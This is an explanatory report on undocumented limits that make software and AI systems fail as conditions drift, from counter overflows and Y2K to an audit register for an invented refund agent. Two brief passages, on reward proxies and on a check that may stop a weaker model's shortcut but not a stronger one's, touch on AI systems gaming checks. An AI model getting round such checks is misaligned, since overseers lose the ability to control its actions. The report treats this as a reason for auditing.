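# Hidden limits in deployed AI systems that fail as conditions slowly change

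## What a hidden limit is and why tests miss it

A hidden limit is a point beyond which software stops working correctly, but which nobody has documented and nothing checks for. The software may work for years until something that changes in ordinary use, such as the date, the number of users or the length of input documents, passes that point. It then fails even though nobody has changed it. Engineers have known about such failures in conventional programs for decades. AI systems have the same problem because they contain a lot of conventional code, and they add new places where hidden limits can occur.

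A storage drive is a simple example. In November 2019, the server maker Hewlett Packard Enterprise warned customers that certain solid-state drives would fail after 32,768 hours of operation, or 3 years, 270 days and 8 hours (HPE, 2019). After that, neither the drive nor its data could be recovered. HPE did not name the cause. Judging by the number, the drives may have counted hours in a signed 16-bit integer, a common format for small whole numbers, which goes up to 32,767 and so would run out at exactly this point. Data centres usually guard against a dead drive by spreading data over several, but drives that enter service together also reach hour 32,768 together, and HPE expected them to fail almost simultaneously.

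A *drifting quantity* is anything that changes in use and carries a system towards a limit. Here it is power-on hours. The *margin* is the limit divided by the drifting quantity's current value. A drive at 16,384 hours has a margin of 2, and it reaches the limit when the margin falls to 1. Often nobody knows the limit, so the highest value anyone has tested is used instead.

*We Found a Ticking Time Bomb in macOS TCP Networking*, by Ryan and Evan of Photon, describes a fault that was much harder to notice than the drives' visible failures. Photon keeps Macs running around the clock to provide messaging for AI agents. The core of Apple's operating system times network connections with a 32-bit counter of milliseconds since the machine started. The counter overflows after 49 days, 17 hours, 2 minutes and 47 seconds and starts again from zero. A line of code lets the clock move only forwards,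 so it rejects the new, smaller value, and the clock stops. Closed connections then never give up their ports (the numbered slots they occupy), which they should do after 30 seconds.

On 1 April 2026 Ryan and Evan opened and closed connections on two Macs as the counter ran out. The number of connections awaiting cleanup had held steady at about 200, but after the counter ran out it only rose. Nine and a half hours later it had reached 8,217 on one machine, with over 3,000 new connections stuck at the first step. The system logged no error. Connections that were already open kept working, and so did ping, the standard check that a machine is reachable. The stopped clock was a *silent failure*, which means wrong output that raises no error or alarm.

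### Where limits can sit in an AI system

An AI system usually has several components, often from different suppliers. The main one is the trained model, a very large set of numbers adjusted during training until the model's outputs fit the training data. A language model processes text in fragments called tokens, and its *context window* is the maximum number of tokens it can process at once.

Training pushes a model towards behaviour that scores well on a *reward function*, which is either a rule or another model. The score is nearly always a *proxy*, something measurable that stands in for what the developer wants. For example, a customer's rating might stand in for whether the customer's problem was solved. The proxy may match what the developer wants over one range of behaviour but not outside it.

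A model that acts, rather than only answering, needs a *scaffold*, which some developers call a harness. This is the software that makes the model an agent: the loop that calls it repeatedly, the tools, the memory and the permissions. The same model can run in different scaffolds. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page from METR, an organisation that measures what AI models can do, its staff choose among several scaffolds for each model they evaluate, then let the agent work up to a limit on tokens and time. On long jobs, a scaffold may use *compaction*, which replaces the agent's earlier context with a summary to free space.

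The serving code underneath is ordinary software that queues requests, runs the model on its hardware and returns the results. The last part of the system is its human staff. In a hypothetical customer-service agent that issues refunds, they would be the people who review doubtful cases, and they can review only so many in a day.

Limits in code and configuration are mostly *fixed limits*, with an exact value such as the size of an integer or a maximum count. The value need not be a power of two. In February 2020 a supplier told HPE of a second defect, in other drives, that took effect at 40,000 hours. Cisco, which also sold affected drives, attributed it to a check that looked for an index passing N when the index could reach N+1. A search for counters about to fill up would have missed this defect.

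A *learned limit* comes from the range of a model's training data and usually has no exact value. A model trained only on short complaints may handle long ones badly, but no file contains the length at which its performance drops. Engineers can look up a fixed limit in the system's files, but they need experiments to find a learned one, and even then they tend to find only an approximate range.

### Why passing tests give so little information

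Suppose a component works whenever the drifting quantity is at or below some limit L, and fails above it. Testers run it at many values up to m, and every run passes. This rules out any limit below m, but it doesn't show where L lies from m upwards, because every run would be certain to pass whether L were just above m or a million times higher. More tests below m would not narrow this range.

A large total of test hours can hide how briefly each unit was tested. If a manufacturer runs 10,000 drives for 1,000 hours each, the total is ten million drive-hours. That is good evidence about failures that happen at random, but it can't show failures that only begin after hour 1,000, because no drive has run that long. Ryan and Evan make the same point about their own bug when they ask who runs a test for 50 days.

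Years of trouble-free use can miss a hidden limit just as a short test can. heise's *Kernel Bug*, a news report on the macOS fault, suggests that few users complained because Apple's regular updates force a restart, which resets the counter to zero before it reaches the limit on most machines. This also makes it hard to tell when the fault was introduced. Photon traced it back to a 2019 release. Tsai (2026), in *Tahoe TCP Overflow Bug*, had run a Mac server for months at a time on later versions without seeing the fault, and cites another writer who found that the relevant lines of code were about six months old. The newer date looks more likely. If it is right, a recent update introduced the limit into a system that had already run for years without trouble.

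In principle, the remedy is a *forward test*, which runs the system at values it should meet later, such as a future date or ten times today's load. This raises m. It can show that no limit lies between current conditions and those the operator expects, but it cannot rule out a limit beyond them.

### How much time is left

Once someone knows the limit, or has a tested value to stand in for it, the time left is simple arithmetic. Let x be the present value of the drifting quantity. If it grows by a steady amount r in each unit of time, the time left is

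T = (L − x) / r

A drive that has run for 20,000 hours and never switches off adds 24 hours a day, so it has (32,768 − 20,000) / 24 = 532 days. If the quantity instead doubles every D months, then

T = D × log₂(L / x)

The margin is L / x, and its base-2 logarithm is the number of times x can double before it reaches L. If L is only the highest tested value, T is the time until x exceeds the tested range, and the system may keep working after that.

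One AI quantity that grows quickly is METR's measure of capability, the time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human would need, that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the time horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. A tenfold margin is 3.32 doublings, so a quantity growing at that pace would use it up in about 12 months.

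Twelve months is less than most people would guess for a tenfold margin. Someone who saw the quantity rise 21% in the first month and extrapolated in a straight line would expect the margin to last 42 months. The quantity is still at half the limit 3.6 months before it reaches the limit. Making the limit ten times larger adds only one more year.

The growth rate is also an assumption that can go out of date. In January, METR (2026) gave the long-run doubling time as 6 to 7 months, at which a tenfold margin would last between 20 and 23 months. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked METR's analysis and found that doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, while one kind of systematic error could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3. A 10% error in D changes the twelve months by a little over one month. An error in x by a factor of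 2.3 changes the answer by only about 4.3 months, because x is inside the logarithm.

The time horizon measures how difficult a task a model can manage, so its trend does not forecast how long agents will run in actual use. METR notes that agents are typically several times faster than humans on the tasks they complete. Real work may also lag well behind the benchmark. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's trend with figures that OpenAI and Google published on their internal use of AI. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated task lengths were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. The 3.6-month figure is therefore a fair illustration of fast drift, but an operator's own logs are a better measure of how quickly run lengths or request counts are growing in their system.

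METR's measurements also provide an example of a documented limit. Its task suite contains few very long tasks, and models have been outgrowing it. In May 2026 METR added a notice to its chart: "Measurements above 16 hrs are unreliable with our current task suite". The limit is no longer hidden, so a reader who sees a figure of 20 hours knows to distrust it.

### Slow causes and abrupt effects

Hidden limits are easy to confuse with two other kinds of failure. The first is a gradual loss of accuracy. For example, customers start using new words for things, and a model gets slightly more of their messages wrong each month. Anyone who measures accuracy regularly will see the decline. The second is a sudden failure caused by a sudden change, as when a supplier changes a data format overnight and the system breaks in the morning. People usually know where to look for the cause because the change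 happened just before the failure.

When a system has a hidden limit, a gradual change in conditions eventually causes a sudden drop in accuracy. Accuracy stays flat until the system reaches the limit, so any warning has to come from monitoring the quantity that is drifting.

Real cases mix the three. The macOS clock stopped in an instant, but the ports ran out over hours, and sooner on a busy machine than on an idle one. That delay hides the cause. Tsai quotes a Mac owner who was sure the bug had occurred at home but had just rebooted each time. Learned limits are even harder to classify, since a model's accuracy may decline gradually over a stretch of unfamiliar inputs. A shock can also make a slow drift reach the limit early. If load is growing steadily, one unusually busy day may cross the limit months before the formula's date, so x should be the peak value rather than the average.

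### Lehman's principle of software uncertainty

Meir Lehman, a computer scientist who spent decades studying how large programs change, argued that no team, however careful, can list every hidden limit in a system. Middlesex University dates his principle of software uncertainty to 1988, and Lehman and Ramil (2003) set out the reasoning in *Software Evolution*.

The real world has an unbounded number of attributes. A program that solves a problem or supports an activity in that world deals with only a finite number of them, because people write it in finite time. For every attribute left out, the program relies on at least one assumption, if only that the attribute does not matter, so it relies on an unbounded number of assumptions. Some of these become false as the world changes, and nobody can know in advance exactly which, so nobody can guarantee that the program will keep giving satisfactory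 results.

Lehman and Ramil present this as the outline of a proof, and most of the assumptions it counts will never do any harm. They also claim that every failed system they had recently examined, including the Ariane 5 rocket, failed because of an implied assumption that was wrong from the start or became wrong later. That is weaker evidence than it sounds, since almost any failure can be described that way afterward. The argument is more useful as a guide to searching for harmful assumptions. If no list of assumptions can be complete, it makes sense to start with what is changing and ask which assumptions each change could break. The use of two-digit years, which caused the Y2K problem, rested on one assumption among countless others, but that assumption was certain to fail when the year 2000 arrived.

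The paper also suggests a reason for the abruptness. Engineers build tolerance into physical structures, whereas a logical statement has one precise meaning and no tolerance unless somebody foresaw the need and wrote extra code. This explanation fits fixed limits well but learned limits less well. Lehman and Ramil also point out that installing and using a program changes its surroundings. An agent that handles requests well attracts more of them, so its own success causes part of the drift. They advised recording assumptions as people make them, and reviewing them on a schedule and after any change in the program or its surroundings. In 2003 they knew of only one inspection procedure that called for anything similar.

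## How slowly triggered limits failed in older software

Engineers and official inquiries have closely examined several hidden limits in older software. Their accounts describe what the designers assumed, what later changed, why the tests kept passing, what happened at the limit, and how someone found it or could have found it. In most of these cases, what slowly changed was time. The exception is the Ariane 5 rocket, where conditions changed all at once when engineers moved working software into a new vehicle.

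### Two-digit years

Programmers in the early decades of computing often stored a year as two digits, so that 1965 became 65. A punched card had only 80 columns, and a full year took four of them. Memory was also scarce and expensive, according to GIXtools' *Debian shifts to 64-bit time storage to head off Epochalypse*, so dropping the "19" from every date in a large file saved money. Programmers assumed that every date would fall between 1900 and 1999, or that someone would replace the program before this stopped being true.

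Two-digit years work as long as every date falls between 1900 and 1999. In 1999, a program that calculates the age of someone born in 1965 subtracts 65 from 99 and gets 34. In 2000, it subtracts 65 from 0 and gets −65. A program that checks for impossible ages would reject this, but one that ignores the minus sign would record a believable but wrong age of 65. Sorting by year also fails, because 00 comes before 99. Tests that used only dates before 2000 could not reveal these errors.

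The latest date a program had to handle moved slowly forward, and it was often well past the current date. A 30-year bond issued in 1970, for example, matures in 2000. *Forward to the Past* (Umbelino, 2026) credits the programmer Bob Bemer with the earliest documented warning, in 1958, and reports that brokerage firms began serious repairs in the 1980s because of bond maturity dates. By 1987 the New York Stock Exchange had spent over $20 million and hired 100 programmers to do this work. Firms whose programs handled the most distant dates reached the limit first, so their problems were an early warning to everyone else.

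Some repairs widened the year to four digits. Others kept two digits and used a rule to guess the century, a method called windowing. Teams also listed their systems and tested them with the clock set forward. When 2000 arrived, the result was mostly "silly glitches", according to *The Y2K Bug In BSD 2.11 That Survived 2000* (Posch, 2026), which credits the engineers who had done the repairs. People still dispute how much of the spending was necessary. The bug in Posch's title was in an old version of the Unix operating system and apparently came to light only in 2026. A limit can evidently stay unnoticed for decades after the system has passed it if few people use the software and the error does little harm.

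### The 2038 limit

Unix and the many systems that copied its method store time as the number of seconds since the start of 1970. For decades they usually stored this count as a signed 32-bit integer, whose highest value is 2³¹ − 1, or 2,147,483,647. The count will reach that value at 03:14:07 UTC on 19 January 2038. One second later, a 32-bit count will wrap round to its lowest value, which a computer will read as 13 December 1901.

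Unix's designers knew that its time counter would run out. As described in the first Unix manual, in 1971, the system counted time in sixtieths of a second, and a 32-bit counter running at that rate fills up in less than two and a half years. Counting whole seconds extended this to 68 years. Umbelino quotes Dennis Ritchie, co-creator of the C programming language, on the choice of starting date: "Let's pick one thing that's not going to overflow for a while." That was reasonable for an operating system in the 1970s, but it became a hidden limit for people who later built routers and fuel gauges on the same design and may never have asked how their devices stored the time.

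In early December 2026 the count stood at about 1.8 billion, a margin of 1.2. The count grows by exactly one a second, so just over eleven years remain. For a clock, the time left is much more useful than the margin, which makes the limit look alarmingly close.

Programs that calculate future dates reach the limit sooner, and some have already failed. AOLserver, a web server, gave database requests a timeout of one billion seconds, intended to mean that they would never time out. From 13 May 2006, adding a billion seconds to the current time gave a date beyond the limit, so the result wrapped round into the past and the software crashed. An Oracle login product began to fail in March 2022 because it set a cookie to expire 500 million seconds ahead.

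In January 2022, Microsoft's Exchange mail servers exceeded the same maximum with a date label. Their malware filter labelled each update with the year, month, day and a serial number, then treated the label as an integer. The first label of 2022 was 2201010001, which is too large for a signed 32-bit integer. Affected servers stopped working properly until administrators switched the filter off. A search for code that counts seconds would have missed this bug.

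The standard fix is a 64-bit count of seconds, which lasts about 292 billion years. The change is difficult because separately compiled programs and libraries must agree on the size of a time value. A program built for the old size can misread data from a library that uses the new one. Old files and databases may also have room for only 32 bits.

Repairs to general-purpose systems are well advanced. The kernel at the core of Linux has supported 64-bit time on 32-bit machines since 2020. Debian, a widely used version of Linux, switched to 64-bit time on nearly all its supported hardware types in version 13, released in August 2025. On two 32-bit types, its developers told users to rebuild any outside software and check it for "possibly silent data loss". They left i386, the old 32-bit PC type, out of the switch because its main purpose is to run legacy programs. According to Debian's *Issues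 to be aware of for trixie* (version 13's code name), i386 also no longer has an official kernel or installer.

Devices already in the field are in a worse state, though nobody has a reliable count. In January 2026 Umbelino, of the security company Bitsight, sampled about 1.5 million public servers that distribute the time over the internet. Roughly 200,000 returned enough detail to assess, and almost 60% of these ran 32-bit operating systems. This is a rough indicator of risk, because servers that report their version may be older than the rest, and a 32-bit system may already use 64-bit time. Umbelino also points out that a modern 64-bit machine can fail because of one old program or file format.

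Boa is a small web server that manufacturers built into routers and cameras. Its developers put a note about 2038 on their Y2K page in 1999. They stopped maintaining the program in 2005, but Umbelino still found about 500,000 copies on the open internet. A written warning like this can achieve little, because the owner of a camera has no reason to look for a web server's Y2K page.

The clock in one fuel-tank gauge, for example, will jump to 1901 when it reaches its limit, according to GCVE's vulnerability record *Integer Overflow or Wraparound in Veeder-Root TLS4B Automatic Tank Gauge System* (2025). Users will then be unable to log in or see past readings, and the fault will disrupt leak detection. When CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, published an advisory in October 2025, the manufacturer had promised a fix but had not yet released one. CISA's *Dover Fueling Solutions ProGauge MagLink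 LX4 Devices* lists an integer overflow in another manufacturer's tank monitors, and that company has issued updates.

SecurityWeek's *The Y2K38 Bug Is a Vulnerability, Not Just a Date Problem* reports a warning from Umbelino and fellow researcher Trey Darley that an attacker who can falsify a device's time signal can trigger the 2038 fault today. A tester would also look for the fault by setting a clock past the limit. Older versions of the protocol that distributes the time reach their own limit on 7 February 2036, because they count seconds from 1900.

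### Counters that restart

How long a counter lasts depends on its size and on how fast it runs. If b bits hold the number and the counter advances f times a second, it runs out after

T = 2^b / f seconds

A signed 32-bit integer uses one bit for the sign, which leaves 31 for the number. A counter stored this way fills up after 68 years at one tick a second, or after 248.55 days at a hundred ticks a second. The Mac network clock described earlier used all 32 bits and ticked a thousand times a second, so it stopped after 49.7 days. If a machine fails without explanation after one of these periods, a full counter is a likely cause.

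Electrical power on the Boeing 787 depended on a counter of this kind. Boeing told the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, that a counter in each generator's control unit would overflow after 248 days of continuous power and put the unit into a failsafe mode. The FAA's directive, published in the Federal Register (2015), does not give the counter's size, but a signed 32-bit count of hundredths of a second would overflow after just over 248 days.

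The aircraft had four main units, one for each engine-mounted generator, so the failure of one would not have been a disaster. But if a crew had switched on all four together, their counters would have run out at the same time, and the aircraft would have lost all alternating-current power, whatever the phase of flight. The FAA judged that this could lead to loss of control.

Boeing found the fault in laboratory testing. The directive does not explain why earlier tests missed it, though a test could reveal it only after eight months of continuous power or with the counter set near its limit. Routine power-downs would also have hidden the fault in service by resetting the counter, as updates did on the Macs.

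As a temporary remedy, the FAA ordered operators to switch off the power at least every 120 days, which left a margin of just over 2 even at the end of each interval. It estimated the cost at one hour's work, or $85 per aircraft, and considered the danger serious enough to skip the usual period for public comment. In December 2015, Boeing first issued instructions for installing new software as a permanent repair. The replacement directive, the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2018), gave operators 12 months from 20 November 2018 to install it, so for more than four years the safety of an unrepaired aircraft depended on someone remembering to switch off the power.

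Global Positioning System (GPS) satellites broadcast the date as a week number, counted from 6 January 1980. The original signal has 10 bits for this number, enough for 1,024 weeks, or about 19.6 years. Space in the signal was scarce, and the designers could expect a receiver to determine which 1,024-week period it was in. The number returned to zero in August 1999 and April 2019, and will again in November 2038. A newer signal format has 13 bits, enough for about 157 years.

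The GPS specification states this limit, so the hidden limit is usually in the receiver. Many receivers work out the full date by assuming that it falls within the 1,024 weeks after some fixed date, often around the time the manufacturer wrote the software. A receiver with a fixed date in mid-2010 would work normally through the 2019 rollover and then jump back almost 20 years in early 2030. Its position readings might still be correct, because they depend mainly on the time within the week. Tests using dates before 2030 would pass, including a test of the 2019 rollover, so a tester who didn't know the manufacturer's fixed date could miss the fault.

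### The Patriot battery's clock

On 25 February 1991 a Patriot air-defence battery at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, failed to track an incoming Iraqi Scud missile, which hit a barracks and killed 28 American soldiers. The cause was a rounding error that grew as the system ran, though many people remember it as a counter overflow. The fullest public account is *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) by the GAO, the audit office of the US Congress.

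The Patriot counted time in whole tenths of a second. To predict where a missile would be next, its computer had to convert this count into seconds, using 24-bit registers (small stores for numbers in use). One tenth has no exact binary form, just as one third has no exact decimal form, so the computer had to cut it short. Cutting it off after 23 binary places leaves an error of about 0.000000095. After 100 hours the count was 3.6 million, which still fitted easily into 24 bits, but multiplying the error by that count gives 0.3433 seconds, exactly the figure in the GAO report.

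After detecting a possible Scud, the radar looked for it again only inside a predicted area called the range gate. The timing error moved this area away from the missile, by 7 metres after one hour and by 687 metres after 100, when the error was about a third of a second and the missile was travelling at about five times the speed of sound. Tracking failed once the shift reached 50% of the gate, or about 137 metres, which took about 20 hours. The battery at Dhahran had been running for over 100 hours and did not fire because the system was looking in the wrong part of the sky.

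The designers built the Patriot for Europe, where they expected it to shoot down aircraft and cruise missiles flying at up to about twice the speed of sound, and to operate for only a few hours in one place before moving to avoid detection. In the Gulf War, the batteries stayed put for days and their targets flew about two and a half times as fast. The gate's shift is proportional to both running time and target speed, so both changes used up the margin. Against the targets the designers expected, a gate of the same size would have worked for about 50 hours.

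The Patriot would easily have passed a short test, and the army did not expect long runs. Evidence of the problem came from data recorders that Israeli commanders had attached to their batteries. US commanders had decided against recorders because they feared causing a shutdown. On 11 February the army's Patriot office received Israeli data showing a 20% shift after 8 hours. That is 2.5 percentage points an hour, so the formula for steady growth gives (50 − 20) / 2.5 = 12 more hours until tracking fails at 50%. According to GAO, nobody in the office made this calculation from the data.

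Officials assumed the Israeli case was unusual, but they corrected the software and released the new version on 16 February. On 21 February they told users that "very long run times" could shift the range gate, but did not say how long was too long. They presumed nobody would run a battery long enough for it to fail. The corrected software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack.

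Restarting the system took 60 to 90 seconds and reset the clock to zero, so a message telling crews to restart every few hours would have been enough. The army knew that long runs were bad but not how long was too long, which it could have calculated quickly. It later ran an endurance test to check for other problems with long running times.

### Ariane 5 and the limit nobody declared

The European rocket Ariane 5 broke up and exploded on its first flight, on 4 June 1996. According to the Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), the fault was in the inertial reference system, which measures the rocket's orientation and movement. The rocket carried two of these units, one active and one as a backup, with identical hardware and software. Their design was almost the same as on the earlier Ariane 4.

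Before launch, each unit aligned itself while the rocket stood still on the pad. The alignment software calculated a value called the horizontal bias, which depended on horizontal velocity. It then converted the value from a 64-bit floating-point number into a signed 16-bit integer, whose maximum is 32,767. About 37 seconds after main engine ignition began, the value became too large to convert, which caused an error. The specification required the unit's processor to shut down after any error.

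The backup unit had stopped for the same reason about 0.05 seconds before the active one, so the rocket could not switch to it. The active unit sent out a diagnostic pattern as it failed. The main computer interpreted the pattern as flight data and swung the engine nozzles as far as they would go to correct a deviation that had not occurred. The rocket turned sharply and broke apart under the force of the air.

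The alignment software served no purpose during flight. On Ariane 4 it kept running for about 40 seconds after lift-off in case a hold stopped the countdown in its last seconds. The crew could then resume the countdown without repeating an alignment that took 45 minutes or more. Engineers had added this feature more than ten years earlier, and crews had used it once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence and did not need it. The board presumed that the engineers kept it because they thought it unwise to change software that worked well.

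The developers also left the conversion unprotected deliberately. They had analysed every operation that might cause an error and found seven variables at risk. Each protection added to the processor's load, which they aimed to keep to no more than 80% of capacity. They protected four of the variables and left three unprotected, including the horizontal bias, because they believed that these were either physically limited or had a large margin of safety.

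For the horizontal bias, this was true on Ariane 4. But Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast. If the bias grows in proportion to that velocity, the margin on Ariane 4 must have been less than a factor of about five, and Ariane 5 exceeded it at once. Reusing the software on Ariane 5 was a step change rather than slow drift, and Ariane 4 could have kept flying with the same software indefinitely.

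Several layers of testing and review missed the fault. Partners at several levels of the project had approved the decision to leave three variables unprotected. But the Ariane 5 Inquiry Board found no reference to the reasons in the source code, and there was so much documentation that an outside reviewer was unlikely to find the assumption behind the decision. The board also found no evidence that anyone had used trajectory data to check the three variables. The partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the unit's specification. The supplier tested the unit rigorously for environmental conditions, even beyond those expected on Ariane 5, but never with the movements of an Ariane 5 flight. A ground test with simulated acceleration signals would have exposed the fault.

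The project had another chance in its closed-loop simulations, in which a simulated rocket responds to the real flight computer's commands. Engineers simulated many complete flights, but with software models in place of the two inertial units. The project had originally planned to include the real units but dropped this plan in 1992, partly because the units should already have passed their own tests and partly because the test electronics could not match their precision. The board accepted these reasons as technically valid but thought the decision was wrong, because a less accurate simulation with the real units would have been more useful.

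A simulator includes only what its developers know about the real component, so it will omit any limit they don't know about, and the simulated flight will pass. When investigators later ran the unit's actual software with the trajectory of the failed flight, the software failed in the same way.

The board also noted that the unit's specification did not list the restrictions that came from how the developers had built it. It wrote that declaring such restrictions should be "mandatory for every mission-critical device" and would have helped to show that the unit did not suit Ariane 5's trajectory. One line giving the highest horizontal bias that the software could convert would have been enough, because an engineer could then have compared that figure with the planned flight.

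This remedy fits Ariane 5 unusually well, because the developers had already identified the three unprotected variables and only needed to tell the next team. It would not have helped with limits that nobody had noticed. To find those, the board recommended listing every implicit assumption the code makes about the values it receives, comparing these assumptions with the restrictions on the equipment, and checking the range of every variable. The board also wanted sensors to keep sending their best estimate after an error instead of shutting down, which would make an undiscovered limit less dangerous.

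### What the cases have in common

| Case | Limit | What carried the system to it | What the tests left out | Warning before the failure | Do copies fail together? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-digit years | End of 1999 | Latest date in use | Dates after 1999 | About 41 years from Bemer's warning | Yes, if they handle the same dates |
| 32-bit Unix time | 19 January 2038 | Latest date in use | Dates after the limit | Decades, since the designers knew | Yes, within the same second if their clocks agree |
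| GPS week number | 1,024 weeks | Calendar date | Dates beyond the receiver's own range | Years, if the maker's fixed date is known | The signal does; receivers may fail on different dates |
| Boeing 787 generator control | 248 days | Time since power-on | Eight months of continuous power | Found in the laboratory | Yes, if switched on together |
| Patriot clock | About 20 hours against a Scud | Running time and target speed | Long runs | 14 days from the Israeli data | Only if they have run equally long |
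| Ariane 5 alignment | 32,767 in one variable | Reuse on a faster rocket | The new trajectory | None | Yes, about 0.05 seconds apart |

Most of these limits began as ways to save resources that were sensible at the time. Programmers saved storage by using two-digit years, the GPS designers saved space in a radio signal, and the Ariane developers saved processing time. The problems came later, when the software was still in use but the reasons for these choices were recorded where users were unlikely to look, such as in an old manual or a large set of project documents. The users' tests also covered only the conditions that the designers had originally expected.

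These cases are well known because the failures were deadly or expensive, or would have been, so we can't tell from them what share of hidden limits ever causes harm. Each case also involved a fixed limit or one that followed from it by simple arithmetic. Once someone looked in the right place, a short calculation gave the point of failure, even for the Patriot. We can't do this calculation for a learned limit, so these cases are a better guide to the code around an AI model than to the model itself.

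The amount of warning did not determine the outcome. Operators had little notice of Boeing's fault, but the FAA gave them an exact interval and an easy action to take, and they could keep flying. The Patriot office had two weeks, and a restart would have taken less than two minutes, but its message did not include a restart interval. The exact second of the 2038 failure has been public for decades, yet Umbelino argues that manufacturers are still producing vulnerable devices.

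Backups protect against a limit only if the copies reach it at different times. The Ariane programme had designed its backup for random hardware faults, which are unlikely to hit two units at once. Because the second unit ran the same software on the same inputs, it gave no protection against an error in that software. The 787's four control units had the same weakness when they were started together, as did HPE's storage drives. Starting identical units at different times would keep them from reaching a running-time limit together, but it would not help with a limit that depends on the date or on a trajectory the units share.

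## Listing what changes and deciding how far to search

No list of hidden limits can be complete, so an audit starts by listing what is changing around the system. Y2K teams knew the date was changing and had to find everything that depended on it. Many things change at once around an AI system, so listing them is a larger part of the work.

### The five phases of a Y2K programme

GAO's *Year 2000 Computing Crisis* (1997), a guide for US federal agencies, sets out five phases. In the awareness phase, an agency defines the problem, puts someone in charge and wins senior managers' support. In assessment, it lists its systems, works out what would happen if each one failed and sets priorities. In renovation, it converts, replaces or retires systems. In validation, it tests the results, partly by running systems with their clocks set forward and back. In implementation, it puts the new systems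 into service, with contingency plans in case they fail.

GAO expected validation to take more than a year and over half the money, so agencies needed to finish their repairs by mid-1998. Many were already behind schedule. By the end of August 1997, only 12 of the 24 main departments and agencies had completed their assessments, and the other 12 accounted for about 70% of the expected cost.

An AI audit can borrow most directly from the assessment phase. GAO told agencies to begin with their core functions, such as paying veterans' benefits, and to link every system to the function it supported. The inventory recorded each system's owner, programming language, data exchanges with other systems, and whether its source code was available. It also had to cover equipment outside the computing department, such as telephone exchanges and building controls. Agencies then ranked the systems by how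 soon they expected a failure and how much it would harm their work. They had to convert or replace mission-critical systems and were supposed to do the same for important ones, while marginal ones could wait.

Making such a list was hard. Martyn Thomas, a software engineer who led Deloitte's international Y2K consulting for several years, describes a meeting with 60 IT directors from one large British company in *What Really Happened in Y2K?* (2017). He found that none of them was confident they could rebuild their key systems without introducing errors. Programmers had often made corrections in private copies of the code, written nothing down, and then left.

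The operator of an AI agent is likely to have similar gaps. Prompts and configuration files may have no clear owner, and a company that rents a model from a supplier usually can't see the model's training data. Agencies had the same difficulty with commercial software, because most suppliers kept their code secret. GAO advised them to run tests and review the suppliers' warranties carefully. The operator of a rented model can ask the supplier what lengths, languages and amounts it has tested.

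### A register of drifting quantities

For an AI system, the list can take the form of a register with one row for each drifting quantity. These nine are a reasonable start:

| Drifting quantity | What to measure | What could make it jump |
|---|---|---|
| Date | Latest date the system handles, including expiry dates | A product with a longer warranty |
| Input length | Longest document or conversation | Customers start attaching whole contracts |
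| Run length | Longest run without a restart | A new task that takes all night |
| Users | Requests in the busiest hour | A sale or a service outage |
| Tools | Number of tools the agent can choose from | Two teams merge their agents |
| Agents | Number running at once or sharing an account | Another department copies the agent |
| Prices | Largest sum in one transaction | A more expensive product line |
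| Model capability | Score on a fixed set of tasks | A new model from the supplier |
| Load on human reviewers | Cases an hour at the busiest time | Staff leave, or a new rule sends them more cases |

Model capability belongs in the register, even though a more capable model is usually welcome, because other parts of the system may depend on the model's weaknesses. For example, a check that stopped a weaker model from taking a shortcut may not stop a stronger one.

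Each row needs an owner, a present value, a growth rate, the highest tested value and the effect of crossing it. The owner should have the authority to act on the number. If nobody can supply the highest tested value, the blank is worth recording because the team doesn't know its margin. When describing the effect, the owner should include whether anyone would notice the failure, since a silent one can do harm for months before anyone starts a repair.

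### The register for an invented refund agent

Take the invented customer-service agent, which looks up orders, pays refunds and sends doubtful cases to staff for approval. Its register might contain these four rows:

| Drifting quantity | Owner | Present value | Growth | Limit or stand-in | Effect of crossing | Time left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human approvals | Support manager | 50 an hour | Doubles every 6 months | Staff capacity of 100 an hour | A growing queue, or staff who approve without reading | 6 months |
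| Run length | Lead engineer | 2 hours | Doubles every 3.6 months | Tested to 8 hours | Unknown behaviour late in a run | 7.2 months |
| Conversation length | Product manager | 30 messages | Doubles every year | Tested to 120 messages | The agent may overlook what the customer said earlier | 2 years |
| Largest refund | Finance manager | $800 | 5% a year | Training maximum of $1,000 | The model may misjudge sums it has never seen | About 4.6 years |

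The times come from the doubling formula. Approvals can double once before they reach capacity, which takes 6 months. Run length can double twice, which takes 2 × 3.6 = 7.2 months, and conversation length can also double twice, which takes two years. The largest refund has to grow by a factor of 1.25, which at 5% a year takes log 1.25 / log 1.05, or about 4.6 years.

Sorting these rows by margin would put them in the wrong order. The largest refund has the smallest margin, 1.25, but the most time left. Run length and conversation length both have a margin of 4, but one will reach its limit in about seven months and the other in two years.

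The limits are of different kinds. Staff can't handle more than 100 approvals an hour, so the only remedies are to add capacity or send them fewer cases. But nobody knows how the agent performs beyond 8 hours or 120 messages, and it may work perfectly well. A successful 16-hour test would add another 3.6 months to the run-length row without any change to the agent.

Small changes in the inputs can greatly change how much time is left. If 50 approvals an hour is an average and the busiest hour brings 75, staff will reach capacity at busy times in about 2.5 months instead of 6. The run-length row uses METR's doubling time as an illustration. If run length in the agent's own logs doubled every six months instead, the team would have a year before run length reaches the limit.

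The support manager must also decide early enough to leave time for the fix. GAO worked backwards from the end of 1999, allowing for both repairs and tests, and the manager should do the same. If it takes four months to hire and train reviewers, the manager has two months to decide.

### Picking the assumptions that matter most

A register like this one extends present trends into the future, so it will miss a sudden change of direction. Researchers at RAND, an American research institute, had this problem when they helped the US Army plan up to 30 years ahead. They developed a method that starts from the assumptions behind an existing plan instead of from a forecast. *Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993) defines an assumption as an assertion about the future that underlies an organisation's current operations or plans. An assumption is important if the organisation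 would have to change those plans significantly when it proved false, and vulnerable if a plausible event could make it false within the period the plan covers.

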